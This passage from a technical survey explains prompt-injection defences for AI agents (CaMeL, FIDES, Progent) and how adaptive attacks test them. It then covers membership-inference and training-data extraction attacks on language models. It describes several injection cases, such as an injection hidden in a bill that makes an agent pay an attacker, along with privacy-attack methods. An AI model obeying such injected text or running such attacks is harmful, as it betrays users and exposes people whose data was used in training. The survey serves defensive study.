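CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), combines the dual-LLM and code-then-execute patterns and also tracks where each piece of data came from. Suppose one of the retailer's sales staff asks an assistant to "send the report to the client named in my notes". The planning model receives this request and a list of tools, but neither the notes nor the report. It writes a program along these lines:

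```
notes  = read_file("notes")
client = ask_reader("What is the client's email address?", notes)
report = read_file("report")
send_email(to=client, attachment=report)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the program:

1. It fetches the notes and tags them with their source and the people allowed to read them.
2. It passes the notes to a second model, which has no tools. This model returns an email address.
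3. It stores the address under the name "client" and tags it as coming from the notes. The planning model doesn't see the address.
4. It fetches and tags the report.
5. Before sending anything, it checks the tags against a policy for the email tool. The policy might require that the address come from a source outsiders can't edit, and that the recipient be allowed to read the report.
6. If the call passes, the interpreter sends the email. Otherwise it blocks the call or asks the employee to approve it.

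Now suppose the notes include a message pasted from a supplier, and the message contains an injection. An instruction to email the customer database to the attacker would achieve nothing, because the model that reads it has no tools and the program has no such step. But the injection could make that model return the attacker's address instead of the client's. Separating the two models doesn't prevent this, but the policy check can if the tag shows that the notes contain outside text. If the software treats everything in the employee's own files as trusted, the report goes to the attacker.

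*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* summarises CaMeL's published results, which are strong. With OpenAI's o3 model, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks in AgentDojo, the simulated workplace benchmark, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. No injection of the kind CaMeL was designed to stop succeeded, but CaMeL used nearly three times as many tokens as the undefended agent.

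CaMeL's developers also demonstrated leaks that the tags miss. For example, a program might load a web page only if a customer's account is overdue. The request contains no private data, but whoever runs the page can learn about the account from whether the request arrives.

### Labels in FIDES

FIDES, a Microsoft system, applies the same idea more selectively. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give every piece of data two labels, one for whether it is trusted and one for who may read it. Text based on several sources is untrusted if any of them is. Its permitted readers are the people who may read all of them:

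R(x combined with y) = R(x) ∩ R(y)

If Ana, Ben and Cara may read the report, and Ben, Cara and Dev may read the notes, only Ben and Cara may receive a summary of both. Before a tool sends data out, the software checks that every recipient may read it. For actions with serious consequences, another policy blocks the call if untrusted text influenced it. An operator can relax this policy for one argument, for instance by allowing untrusted text in the body of a message but not in the recipient field.

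These rules would soon leave an ordinary agent unable to act, because a model that reads one untrusted email passes the untrusted label on to everything it does next. FIDES therefore replaces untrusted parts of a tool result with named variables and leaves the rest visible to the planning model. If the planner needs information about the hidden text, it can query a model without tools and restrict the form of the answer. The planner needs only a yes or no, for example, when a user asks it to check three emails for a meeting invitation and add any meeting to the calendar. An attacker who controls an email then controls one bit of the planner's input. The meeting details go straight from a variable to the calendar tool, so the attacker could still create a fake meeting.

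In tests with GPT-4o and a fixed attack, 152 injections succeeded against an ordinary agent and none against FIDES, once the researchers had removed misjudged cases. With FIDES's policies switched off, 21 succeeded, so hiding the text wasn't enough by itself. FIDES also completed fewer tasks than the ordinary agent when there was no attack: 59% of office tasks compared with 75%, and 53% of banking tasks compared with 99%. Applying the same policies to the ordinary agent cut its banking score to 38%. A stronger model, o1, made better use of the variables and raised FIDES's score on travel tasks from 41% to 68%.

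### Rules on tool calls

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) leaves the agent as it is and checks its tool calls against a set of rules. Each rule names a tool and the arguments it may take, such as "post to Slack, but only to Alice". The software blocks any call that no rule allows.

A language model writes the first set of rules from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. That model may read hostile text too, so a logic solver compares the proposed policy P′ with the current policy P. Let A(P) be the set of tool calls that P allows. If

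A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

the change adds no permissions, and the software applies it automatically. Any other change needs approval, either from a person or under a preset rule. An injection can therefore fool the model that writes the rules without silently gaining a new permission.

On AgentDojo, Progent reduced successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0% of scenarios, even with a simulated user who approved every change. The researchers left out two attacks that steered the agent towards a different hotel, because rules on tools can't distinguish one legitimate booking from another.

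A simpler rule is to take away dangerous tools as soon as the agent reads anything untrusted. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) analyses this rule with computer-checked proofs. They compare the agent with an imaginary version that follows the same plan under the same restrictions but never obeys untrusted text. The agent counts as secure if an attacker can learn nothing from it that the imaginary version wouldn't also reveal.

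A system meets this standard if, before the first untrusted text arrives, it removes every tool that an injection could call. The proof assumes that each injection triggers a single call and that secrets don't affect when the model obeys. If the system removes the email tool just after the agent opens a message, an injected call can run in between. Removing the tool also means that an agent that has read an email can no longer answer it. Dongol points out that a system that blocks every call would also meet the standard, so an operator has to measure usefulness separately.

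### Adaptive tests

Many earlier defences looked better than they were because they were tested against fixed attacks. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences with a language model that revises its injections over six rounds per target, using only each version's success rate as feedback. The table shows selected results for agents running GPT-4o-mini, across 389 attack scenarios in banking, workplace chat and travel.

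| Defence | Type | Fixed attack succeeds | Adaptive attack succeeds | Tasks completed without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 58.6% | 52.4% | 66.7% |
| PIGuard | Filter | 0.0% | 28.0% | 43.9% |
| DataFilter | Filter | 12.6% | 33.4% | 64.9% |
| DRIFT | Planned tool calls, with a model as judge | 2.6% | 6.4% | 49.1% |
| Progent | Rules on tool calls | 8.2% | 7.7% | 63.2% |
| ROPE | Tracks where sensitive arguments came from | 6.4% | 4.4% | 59.6% |
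| CaMeL | Separate models and tracked data | 0.0% | 0.0% | 26.3% |

PIGuard, a classifier that removes suspicious sentences, blocked every fixed attack. In one successful adaptive attack, a user asked the agent to pay a bill, and the attacker had written the injection into the bill as an ordinary entry with a new account number. No sentence looked like an instruction, so PIGuard passed the whole bill to the agent, which paid the attacker.

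CaMeL resisted the adaptive attack best. Across five models, the attack succeeded in at most 1.8% of scenarios, and all the successes were in travel scenarios. But CaMeL completed only 26% to 53% of ordinary tasks, compared with 77% in its original evaluation. Different models and tasks probably explain part of the gap, since CaMeL's planner has to write a correct program without seeing the data.

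The rankings changed on a second benchmark, which covers coding, shopping and everyday errands. With GPT-4o-mini, Progent completed 7% of the tasks, compared with 47% for an undefended agent, and attacks still succeeded in 28.5% of the everyday scenarios. ROPE completed 43% of all tasks with a 2.9% attack success rate, although some of the same researchers developed it. Ma and colleagues didn't run CaMeL on this benchmark because it needs detailed policies for each setting. In an earlier test, it completed none of the tasks.

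LaunchSafe, a security company, ran a smaller test of Progent for *Adaptive Evaluation*, using an agent built on Qwen2.5-7B, a weak open-weight model. Progent reduced the average attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%. An attack designed to trick Progent's rule-writing model succeeded only 2.6% of the time, but that may reflect a poor attack as much as a good defence, because disguising the instruction also made the agent less likely to follow it. Under attack, the agent completed 27% of its tasks with Progent and 45% without it. Progent also required about 15 times as many model calls.

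These results suggest that rules enforced outside the model are harder to defeat than filters. But six rounds of revision is much less effort than Nasr and colleagues put into the attacks that broke twelve other defences, and they did not test any of the designs in this section.

### Attacks that stay within the rules

None of these designs checks whether an answer is true. An injected review could make the retailer's assistant give out a scammer's telephone number as the helpline. The attack needs no tool call, so the software has nothing to block. CaMeL's developers explicitly exclude this kind of harm from its aims.

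An attacker can also misuse an action that the task requires. An agent must call the payment tool to pay a bill, and the account number often appears only on the bill. A rule can restrict payments to known suppliers, but then the agent can't pay a new one. An attacker can similarly get an agent with permission to buy a kettle to choose the attacker's kettle.

Requests that let untrusted text determine what the agent does next are harder still, such as doing everything on a to-do list at a web address or reading a letter and dealing with it. Ma and colleagues found that adaptive attacks beat PIGuard in 54% of scenarios with such open-ended requests and in 17% of those where the user had specified everything. Progent, DRIFT and ROPE kept the rate to 11% or less for both kinds of request, though the open-ended group contained only four user tasks. Progent and DRIFT often blocked attacks by allowing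 only tools that read data, which presumably stopped the user's task as well. Many of FIDES's failures in banking also involved open-ended requests, in which the user had told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions.

Benchmarks with few tasks that depend on what the agent reads along the way therefore make these designs look better than they are. Wang and colleagues tested eight defences on such tasks, and none combined strong security with usefulness and speed. Some of the defences that restrict actions refused so early that the agent was useless for complex tasks.

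### Asking the user

CaMeL and Progent can pass difficult cases to a person, but this works only if the person reads the request. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people will approve unsafe actions, and Costa and colleagues call the problem confirmation fatigue. Neither team measured it. If an employee sees 40 requests a day and one in 2,000 is hostile, the employee will approve harmless requests for about 50 working days between attacks, and is likely to be clicking "approve" out of habit by the time the next attack arrives.

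Asking for approval less often should help. In Progent's tests, only 6% of policy changes added permissions and so needed approval. Human review reduced the attack success rate to zero, but the researchers assumed the reviewer had strong security awareness and would never allow payments to arbitrary recipients.

Approval also protects the user better when it covers the exact action. In one of Dongol's examples, Alice approves a reply, but the software records only that the agent may send one email. An injected instruction uses up that permission by emailing out her private data, and her reply is never sent. If Alice approves the exact recipient and text, the software blocks the injected email. The approval screen should therefore show the actual values. It should also come from ordinary software rather than the model, since SafeBreach's attack on Gemini worked because the model worded the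 approval questions.

### The retailer's assistant

CaMeL, FIDES and Progent all assume an honest user, which the retailer can't do on a public website. The retailer's best protection against a hostile visitor is still to use software that restricts the order lookup to the logged-in customer and ignores any name or number the model supplies. The assistant then can't help people who have forgotten their password or want to trace a gift someone else bought.

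An action selector would suit most of the remaining work. The model could choose among showing an order's status, displaying the cancellation policy and opening a cancellation form, and ordinary software would produce the result. This would handle the kettle question well, because the customer would see the delivery status and a button to cancel. However, the assistant couldn't discuss the result or combine it with other information in a tailored reply.

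A model without tools could read each review separately and return scores for noise, speed and reliability. A hostile review could then distort only its own scores. Customers would lose the written summary, including any complaint that doesn't fit the categories. To keep the summary, the retailer could have a model without tools write it from the reviews alone, then send it straight to the customer's screen with links and images removed. The summary might still contain lies, but the model writing it would have no order data to leak.

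The software should never change an address based on the courier's note alone. It could show the customer the old and new addresses and ask for confirmation, though this would cause a delay if the customer is away.

Staff assistants need tighter limits because they can often search every customer's records and read email from strangers. The retailer could remove the tools for sending email and opening web pages before the assistant reads an outside message, and restore them only in a new conversation that contains none of that text. An employee could still ask for a summary of a complaint and a draft reply, but would have to check and send the reply themselves. This would prevent the assistant from working through the complaints inbox overnight, which may have been the main reason the retailer bought it.

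## Membership inference: telling whether a record was in the training data

Even someone who can only ask an assistant ordinary questions may learn whether a particular record was in its training data, so restricting the assistant's tools does not protect the data in its weights.

Membership alone can reveal a diagnosis if a clinic trained the model only on records of patients with one disease. Membership in the retailer's 50,000 support conversations reveals only that a customer once contacted support, which most customers wouldn't mind others knowing. Membership would reveal more if the retailer had trained a model only on cases of suspected fraud.

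Shokri and colleagues distinguish membership inference from what a model reveals about people in general. For example, a model may learn that a certain symptom often accompanies a certain disease. Anyone can then draw conclusions about a person with that symptom, even if that person's data was not in the training set, and no useful model can avoid this. Membership inference concerns only the extra information a model reveals about the people whose records it was trained on.

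### The membership game

Researchers usually define the attack as a game. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, give these rules:

1. A challenger draws a training set at random from a larger population of records and trains a model on it.
2. The challenger tosses a coin. On heads, the challenger picks a record from the training set. On tails, the challenger draws a new record from the same population.
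3. The attacker receives the record, can query the model and can draw other records from the population.
4. The attacker guesses whether the record was in or out.

Random guessing is right half the time. Because training records and non-training records come from the same population, an attacker can do better only by using information from the model. Differential privacy puts a mathematical limit on how much better the attacker can do.

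Most attacks give each record a score and flag it as a member if the score passes a threshold. The true-positive rate is the share of members that the attack flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of non-members that it flags. Many papers also report the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen member gets a more member-like score than a randomly chosen non-member. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

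### From a loss threshold to LiRA

The simplest attack flags a text as training data if the model's loss on it is below a fixed threshold. On an image classifier that Carlini and colleagues trained, this attack was right 60% of the time. But it was right only 48% of the time about the 1% of images with the lowest loss, where it should have been most reliable, so it couldn't confidently identify any members. It could confidently identify some non-members, because it was always right about the 1% with the highest loss.

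Shokri and colleagues had earlier introduced shadow models, which an attacker trains to imitate the target. The attacker chooses their training data and so knows which records each one was trained on. The attacker then trains a classifier to tell from a shadow model's output whether a record was in its training data, and applies that classifier to the target's outputs. The shadow models' training data can come from a population similar to the target's, or the attacker can generate it by querying the target. With generated data alone, the attack reached 90% accuracy on the retail models hosted by Google. On a model trained on Texas hospital discharge records, an attack with shadow models was right more than 70% of the time.

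LiRA, the likelihood-ratio attack that Carlini and colleagues developed, uses shadow models to judge each record by its own standard. The attacker trains many of them, half with the record and half without it. For each model, the attacker takes the probability p that it gives to the correct answer and converts it to a score:

s = ln( p / (1 − p) )

The scores from each half roughly follow a bell curve, so the attacker needs only the mean μ and variance σ² of each. Finally, the attacker computes the score s from the target model and compares how likely it is under the two curves:

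Λ = N(s; μᵢₙ, σ²ᵢₙ) / N(s; μₒᵤₜ, σ²ₒᵤₜ)

Here N is the height of the bell curve at s. A large Λ means the target behaves like a model trained on the record. In statistical theory, a likelihood ratio gives the best possible test at any chosen false-positive rate, but LiRA only approximates the ideal ratio because it reduces each model to one number.

In an invented example that uses the loss as the score, shadow models trained on a customer's unusual complaint have an average loss of 1.0 on it, and those trained without it average 1.6, both with a standard deviation of 0.2. If the target's loss is 1.1, the ratio is about 20 to 1 in favour of membership. For "thank you for contacting us", the averages are 0.30 and 0.32, and the target's loss is 0.31. If the two standard deviations are equal, the ratio is 1 and the attacker learns nothing. A loss threshold would have flagged the second text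 before the first, because its loss is lower.

Carlini and colleagues also tested LiRA on a small GPT-2 language model trained for 20 passes over about half a million sentences. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, LiRA with 256 shadow models found 1.4% of the members, while the loss threshold found 0.1%, which is no better than chance. A version that needs less compute uses only shadow models trained without the record, which the attacker can prepare in advance. It found at most a fifth fewer members at the same false-positive rate. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) says LiRA is widely regarded as the best black-box attack at very low false-positive rates.

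### Why average accuracy misleads

Carlini and colleagues compare two hypothetical attacks. One identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses at random about everyone else, while the other is right 50.05% of the time about anybody. Their average accuracy is the same, but only the first does real harm. Someone who uses membership scores to pick out training text from a model's output also needs few false positives.

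The number of members among the candidates matters as well. Suppose an attack flags 5% of members and 1% of non-members, and the attacker tries it on 10,000 candidate records:

| | One in 100 is a member | Half are members |
|---|---|---|
| Members among the candidates | 100 | 5,000 |
| Members flagged | 5 | 250 |
| Non-members flagged | 99 | 50 |
| Share of flags that are correct | about 5% | 83% |

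This share is called the precision. With π as the proportion of candidates who are members, it is

precision = π × TPR / ( π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR )

where TPR and FPR are the true-positive and false-positive rates. An attacker who tests everyone in a town against a clinic's model is in the first column, and nearly every flag will be wrong. An attacker who already has good reason to suspect one person may be in the second. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1%, with the same 5% of members flagged, would raise the precision in the first column to about 34%.

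Laboratory tests usually use equal numbers of members and non-members, so their accuracy figures are of little use for predicting how well an attacker would do when searching a large population.

### Min-K% and the early results on language models

Training even one shadow copy of a large language model is too expensive for most attackers. Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, proposed a method called Min-K% that needs only token probabilities from the target. It is based on the idea that an unfamiliar text usually contains a few words that the model finds very improbable, while a text from the training set contains fewer. The attacker takes the k% of tokens with the lowest probabilities and averages their logarithms:

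Min-K%(x) = (1/E) × Σ ln p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

The sum covers only the selected tokens, and E is the number of them. A high value suggests membership. In the delivery note "parcel left with neighbour", a k of 25 would select one token, "neighbour". Its negative log probability fell from 2.30 to 0.51 after the retailer's fine-tuning. Easily predicted words such as "with" no longer affect the result. Shi and colleagues found that a k of 20 worked best.

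WikiMIA, the benchmark built to test Min-K%, contains 788 Wikipedia articles about events. Half date from before 2017, so the five models tested had probably trained on them, and half date from 2023 or later, so the models could not have. Min-K% reached an average AUC of 0.72 across the models, compared with 0.67 for plain loss. The researchers also applied Min-K% to GPT-3 and took the results as strong evidence that OpenAI had trained the model on copyrighted books.

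### What the attacks had really detected

Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, tested five attacks, including Min-K%, on the Pythia models. These are open models with up to 12 billion parameters, trained on a public dataset called the Pile. The non-members came from a part of the Pile held out of training. No attack reached an AUC of 0.6 on any type of text except computer code, where the best reached 0.72. On the Pile as a whole, the best AUC was 0.56.

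The team gave two main reasons. First, developers usually train large models on an enormous amount of text and pass over it about once, so one document leaves little trace. Second, different pieces of human writing share many phrases. In the average held-out Wikipedia article, about a third of the seven-word sequences also appeared in the training data, which blurs the distinction between members and non-members.

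Duan's team and Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Dataset Inference*, independently found that scores on WikiMIA are higher than these because its members and non-members differ in date. The table shows Min-K%'s scores on different selections of Wikipedia articles.

| Articles labelled as members | Non-members | AUC | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| From before 2017 | From 2023 or later | 0.72 | Shi and colleagues |
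| In the training data | From August 2023 or later | 0.72 | Duan and colleagues |
| In the training data | Held out, same period | 0.52 | Duan and colleagues |
| In the training data | Held out, same period | About 0.5 | Maini and colleagues |
| Held out, so never in the training data | From 2023 or later | 0.7 | Maini and colleagues |

The last row is the most damaging because none of those articles were in the training data, yet Min-K% separated the older ones from the newer ones as well as it had appeared to separate members from non-members. The method was detecting how familiar the model was with a period's topics and language. The test on GPT-3 has a similar weakness, because its threshold came from comparing books that ChatGPT was known to have memorised with books first published in 2023.

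An attacker may be able to pass such a test without using the model. Das and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the words in WikiMIA's articles. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the classifier identified 94.7% of the members at a 5% false-positive rate, much better than the best attack proposed on WikiMIA.

Removing duplicates can introduce a similar flaw. The Pythia developers removed duplicates from the training data of some models. MIMIR, the benchmark from Duan's team, excludes held-out texts that overlap with the training data, but not those that overlap with one another. A rare document can therefore appear twice among the non-members but only once among the members. On some parts of MIMIR, a classifier that used only the words in each text reached an AUC of 0.86.

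Wang and colleagues avoided both problems by using a copy of each Pythia model saved partway through training. The developers had shuffled the training texts beforehand, so texts from before and after that point come from the same population, but the saved model had trained only on the earlier ones. Classifiers with no access to the model scored about 0.5, as expected. All six published attacks also scored about 0.5, ranging from 0.487 to 0.513 on models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters.

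### Thousands of reference models

The attacks in those tests did not use shadow models, so they may have failed because their methods were weak. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) ran LiRA at a scale beyond the reach of ordinary attackers. They trained more than 4,000 shadow models, which they call reference models, with between 10 million and 1 billion parameters. The largest experiment used 100 million web texts, with each model trained on half of them.

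For models trained in the usual way, with one pass over about 20 tokens per parameter, LiRA's AUC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699. This is clearly better than guessing, so the models retain some information about individual texts. Larger models were not consistently easier to attack. LiRA's AUC was highest, at 0.699, on a model with 85 million parameters, and was 0.553 on the largest model.

Repeating the training data made a greater difference. Training a 44-million-parameter model twice on half the data, instead of once on all of it, raised the AUC from 0.620 to 0.744. In a separate experiment with a 140-million-parameter model, the AUC rose from 0.573 after one pass to 0.797 after ten. Longer texts and those used late in training also tended to be more vulnerable.

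Of the 1,000 texts that LiRA rated most likely to be members of another model's training set, 713 were members. Half of all the candidates in this experiment were members. If only one in 100 had been, about 2% of the texts flagged at the same threshold would have been members.

Even for the most extractable of those 713 texts, an attacker who supplied the first 50 tokens would have needed about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of getting the next 50. An attacker can therefore infer that a model trained on a text even when the model is very unlikely to output it. Testing only for extraction does not rule out membership inference.

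The largest of these models is small by current standards. The results suggest that one document in a huge pretraining set is fairly safe from this attack, especially since an outsider couldn't afford the reference models. They are less reassuring for the retailer, which would probably train for several passes over a small set of conversations.

### Membership tests as proof

Authors and publishers, by contrast, want to use these methods to show a court that a developer trained on their work. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that such evidence requires a known false-positive rate, and that nobody can measure that rate for a commercial model.

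The relevant rate is the chance that the test would flag this text if the developer had trained the same model without it:

FPR = Pr[ the test flags x, given a model trained without x ]

To measure the false-positive rate for a record x, one would have to retrain the model many times without x. An outsider doesn't know the rest of the training data and couldn't pay for the retraining. Researchers often test other texts on the existing model instead, which measures the false-positive rate for those texts rather than for x. Suppose half of all models trained without a certain poem would still have a low loss on it, while none would have a low loss on any of the comparison texts. The comparison texts would then give an estimated false-positive rate of zero, but the true rate for the poem would be 50%.

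Rezaei and Liu (2022) found in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* that the attacks they tested often flagged records that merely resembled a training record. A company accused of misusing data could demonstrate this in court to discredit the test.

Maini and colleagues had suggested testing a whole collection of texts, a method called dataset inference. An author supplies published passages that the developer may have used and unpublished ones, such as drafts, that it could not have used. A trusted third party who can see the model's loss runs many membership attacks on both sets. The third party uses half of each set to learn which attacks are informative for this kind of writing, then combines those attacks to score the other halves and tests statistically whether the published passages look more like training data than the unpublished ones.

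Combining many weak signals works in the laboratory. With about 1,000 texts, this method distinguished training data from held-out data in every part of the Pile, with p-values below 0.1. It raised no false alarms when both sets were held out. However, a threshold of 0.1 would allow a false accusation in as many as one case in ten, even if the method's assumptions held.

Zhang and colleagues reject the assumption that drafts are a fair comparison. Once an author publishes a novel, other people quote, review and summarise it. A model can train on that material without training on the novel, which may lower its loss on the published chapters but not on the drafts. This seems a serious problem for well-known works, but a much smaller one for private support conversations that nobody else has seen.

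Dataset inference normally requires the model's loss. *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025) presents a version that uses only the model's text output. This version can fail if the developer trained on less than half of the dataset being tested.

Zhang and colleagues describe three kinds of evidence that avoid the problem. An owner can add a hidden statistical pattern, called a watermark, to the texts before publishing them, or can get the model to reproduce a long passage. The third method is to insert a random string, called a canary. A news site might add a random nine-digit number to an article, then later compare the model's loss on that number with its loss on the other possible numbers. If the developer did not train on the article, the real number is no more likely than any other to rank near the top. The chance that it ranks among the best k is at most

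k / |X|

where |X| is the number of possibilities. With a billion possible numbers, a rank in the top 1,000 would happen by chance at most once in a million times. The owner has to insert the number before the developer collects the data, so this can't help with texts that are already online.

A membership inference method that wouldn't convince a judge can still harm someone if an insurer or a blackmailer is willing to act on a guess.

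### Recent attacks and the access they need

Some of the newest attacks require the model's weights. *AttenMIA*, by Zaree, Al Mamun and colleagues (2026), uses the model's attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on the others. It reached an AUC of 0.996 on WikiMIA, but a classifier can do very well on that benchmark without using the model. *G-Drift MIA*, by Ranjan, Grover and colleagues (2026), adjusts the weights slightly to make a text less probable and measures how much the model's internal state changes. Its non-members were facts from after the model's training or false answers to questions, so the attack may partly be detecting novelty or falsehood. Neither result is good evidence that access to the weights solves membership inference.

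Fine-tuned models are easier to attack because the training set is small and the original model is often available for comparison. The attack in *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2026) requires both models' loss on each token of a chosen text. Earlier attacks averaged the difference between the two losses, which gives too much weight to domain-specific terms. A retailer's product names, for instance, become far more probable after fine-tuning whether or not a particular conversation was in the data.

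The new attack slides short windows along the text. Each window counts as one vote for membership if the fine-tuned model has the lower loss there, so a few extreme tokens can't determine the result. Across eleven datasets, it found 14.6% of members at a 1% false-positive rate, compared with 5.2% for the best earlier attack. In the base-rate example, this would raise precision from about 5% to 13% if one candidate in 100 is a member, and from 83% to 94% if half are.

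An attacker can get these losses by downloading a fine-tuned model whose weights are public. Some software for running models can also return the probabilities of the tokens in the user's own message. The retailer's chat window provides neither the weights nor these probabilities, so the retailer would expose its customers to this attack mainly by publishing its model or offering an interface that returns the probabilities.

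Other attacks need only the model's written answers. In *Pop Quiz Attack*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2026) turn each record into four multiple-choice questions and flag it as a member if the model gets at least two right. They fine-tuned six models, including GPT-4o, on half of each dataset and used the other half as non-members. The average AUC was 0.873 overall and 0.815 on synthetic medical records. Simple questions worked better than complicated ones.

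The rule of two correct answers is too loose for most real attacks. With four options per question, random guessing has a 26% chance of getting at least two right. If one candidate in 100 were a member, fewer than 4% of the flagged records would be members, even if the attack caught every member. Requiring four correct answers would cut the chance of passing by guessing to 0.4%, but would miss more members. The attacker must also know the record well enough to write the questions, and the model might have learned the answers from another document.

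The attack on tokenizers requires no queries to the model. Tong and colleagues download the published vocabulary and train shadow tokenizers on similar web data, some with a particular dataset and some without it. They look for unusual tokens that tend to appear only when that dataset is included. One such token in OpenAI's vocabularies is "davidjl", from a Reddit user's data. The best version of the attack reached an AUC of 0.771 on a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, and larger vocabularies were more vulnerable. The attack tests for whole datasets, such as a website's text, not single records. It would not usually detect the retailer's support conversations, because a company that fine-tunes a bought-in model normally keeps the original tokenizer.

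An attacker may be able to find out whether a document is in a retrieval store using only the chat window. The attacker can quote part of the document and ask about a detail that appears only in the rest. If the document is in the store, the search software will probably fetch it, and the model can answer from its text. This does not depend on what the model has memorised, so it needs no token probabilities or shadow models, and a single copy of the document in the store is enough. A correct answer is not conclusive, because the same detail may appear in another document. The retailer can prevent the attack by restricting searches to documents that the logged-in customer is allowed to read.

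## Memorisation and the extraction of training text

An extraction attack is usually harder than membership inference, but it recovers actual training text, so it can reveal things the attacker didn't already know.

*Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) distinguishes memorisation, which concerns a model's weights, from extraction, which concerns its output. People often confuse the two. Extraction requires memorisation, but a model may have memorised a great deal that nobody can get it to output.

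### Why models memorise some texts

Repetition seems to be the main cause of memorisation. Each time a text appears in training, the software adjusts the model's weights to make that text more probable. A software licence that appears on 100,000 web pages gets 100,000 adjustments, while a complaint that appears once gets a single adjustment, which training on other texts partly undoes. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) found in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* that heavily duplicated passages were easier to extract, whether or not the attacker already had part of the training text.

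Larger models also memorise more. Nasr and colleagues generated a billion tokens from each of two LLaMA models and counted the distinct 50-token passages that also appeared in a large collection of web text. The 7-billion-parameter model produced about 628,000 such passages, and the 65-billion-parameter model about 2.9 million. Longer training has a similar effect. Developers often train small models for longer than is efficient because small models are cheap to run, and the researchers warn that the extra training increases leakage.

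The texts most exposed to extraction are both unpredictable and repeated, such as a contact address at the foot of every page on a website. A model can predict "thank you for contacting us" from general patterns, without storing any particular copy. It can lower its loss on a random order number only by storing it, but unpredictable text takes more capacity to store, and most order numbers appear only a few times in the training data.

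Extraction also depends on how much of the text the attacker can supply, because a longer opening matches fewer documents. Many letters begin with "Dear Sir", but the first 50 tokens of a complaint probably appear in only one document. Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026) found in *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* that models came closer to reproducing personal details when the prompt included more of the text preceding those details.

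### How much a model can store

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured storage by training models on text without any patterns. They built sequences of 64 tokens, drawing each token at random from 2,048 possibilities. Each token therefore carries 11 bits of information, since 2¹¹ is 2,048. A model can predict a random token better than chance only if it has stored something about it, so the researchers could add up how much the model's predictions saved:

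memorised bits = N × S × log₂ V − Σ ( −log₂ p )

N is the number of sequences, S is their length and V is the number of possible tokens. The sum runs over every token in the dataset, and p is the probability the model assigned to that token.

The models stored small datasets completely. As the datasets grew, the amount stored levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Those models had at most 20 million parameters, so applying the figure to models with billions is an extrapolation. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) cites lower estimates from experiments with invented biographies, in which models stored 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training and 1 bit when it appeared 100 times.

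Morris and colleagues mention a recent model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens of text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could store 28.8 billion bits, or about 0.002 bits per training token. That averages about 2 bits for a 1,000-token document, while a random ten-digit phone number takes 33, so the model can't have memorised the average document in any useful sense.

But a model stores more about some texts than others. If each text's share of the storage were proportional to how often it appeared, a 1,000-token document that appeared 1,000 times would get about 1,900 bits, enough for many phone numbers. If ordinary prose takes about 4 bits per token to store, 28.8 billion bits would hold 72,000 novels of 100,000 tokens each, provided the model stored nothing else. Those novels would make up 0.05% of the training text. So a model can have memorised whole books even though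 it has stored almost nothing about most documents.

The researchers also trained models on real web text after removing every duplicate. Once the dataset was large enough, the models completed passages from it no more often than passages they had never trained on. The passages they still completed were easy to predict. In some of these experiments, a membership attack based on loss scored 0.97 (guessing scores 0.5), even though the extraction rate was zero.

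If the retailer's 50,000 support conversations average 400 tokens each, they contain 20 million tokens. An 8-billion-parameter model has room for about 1,400 bits per token, far more than it would need to memorise them. Pretraining has already used much of that space, and some fine-tuning methods change only a small share of the weights, but limited capacity is still unlikely to protect the retailer's customers.

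### Measuring memorisation

Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *The Secret Sharer*, proposed a measure called exposure. It uses canaries, the planted random strings that can also help prove what a developer trained on, and turns a canary's rank by probability into a score:

exposure = log₂ (number of possible strings) − log₂ (rank of the canary)

The retailer could add an invented delivery note with a random nine-digit parcel number. There are a billion such numbers, so the exposure would be about 30 if the planted number ranked first and about 20 if it ranked 1,000th. A number the model had learned nothing about would typically score around 1. The retailer could add one canary once, another ten times and a third 100 times to find out how much repetition its training can tolerate. The test needs token probabilities, which the retailer has if it runs the model itself. It measures only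 the planted strings, so it can't show whether the model has memorised a particular customer's complaint.

In a test of discoverable extraction, the tester gives the model the true beginning of a training passage and checks whether it produces the true continuation. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes the usual version, which uses 50 tokens for each. According to Nasr and colleagues, many models reproduce roughly 1% of their training data in such tests. Some reproduce much less. An audit in *Mimir* (2026), which presents a language model unrelated to the MIMIR benchmark, found matches of 50 tokens or more for at most 0.015% of training documents. The model's small size, under 2 billion parameters, may account for part of the difference.

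The length of 50 tokens, about 37 words, guards against coincidental matches. Nasr and colleagues compared news articles with older training sets. Apart from direct quotations, they found no overlap longer than 25 tokens, and doubled that figure to be safe.

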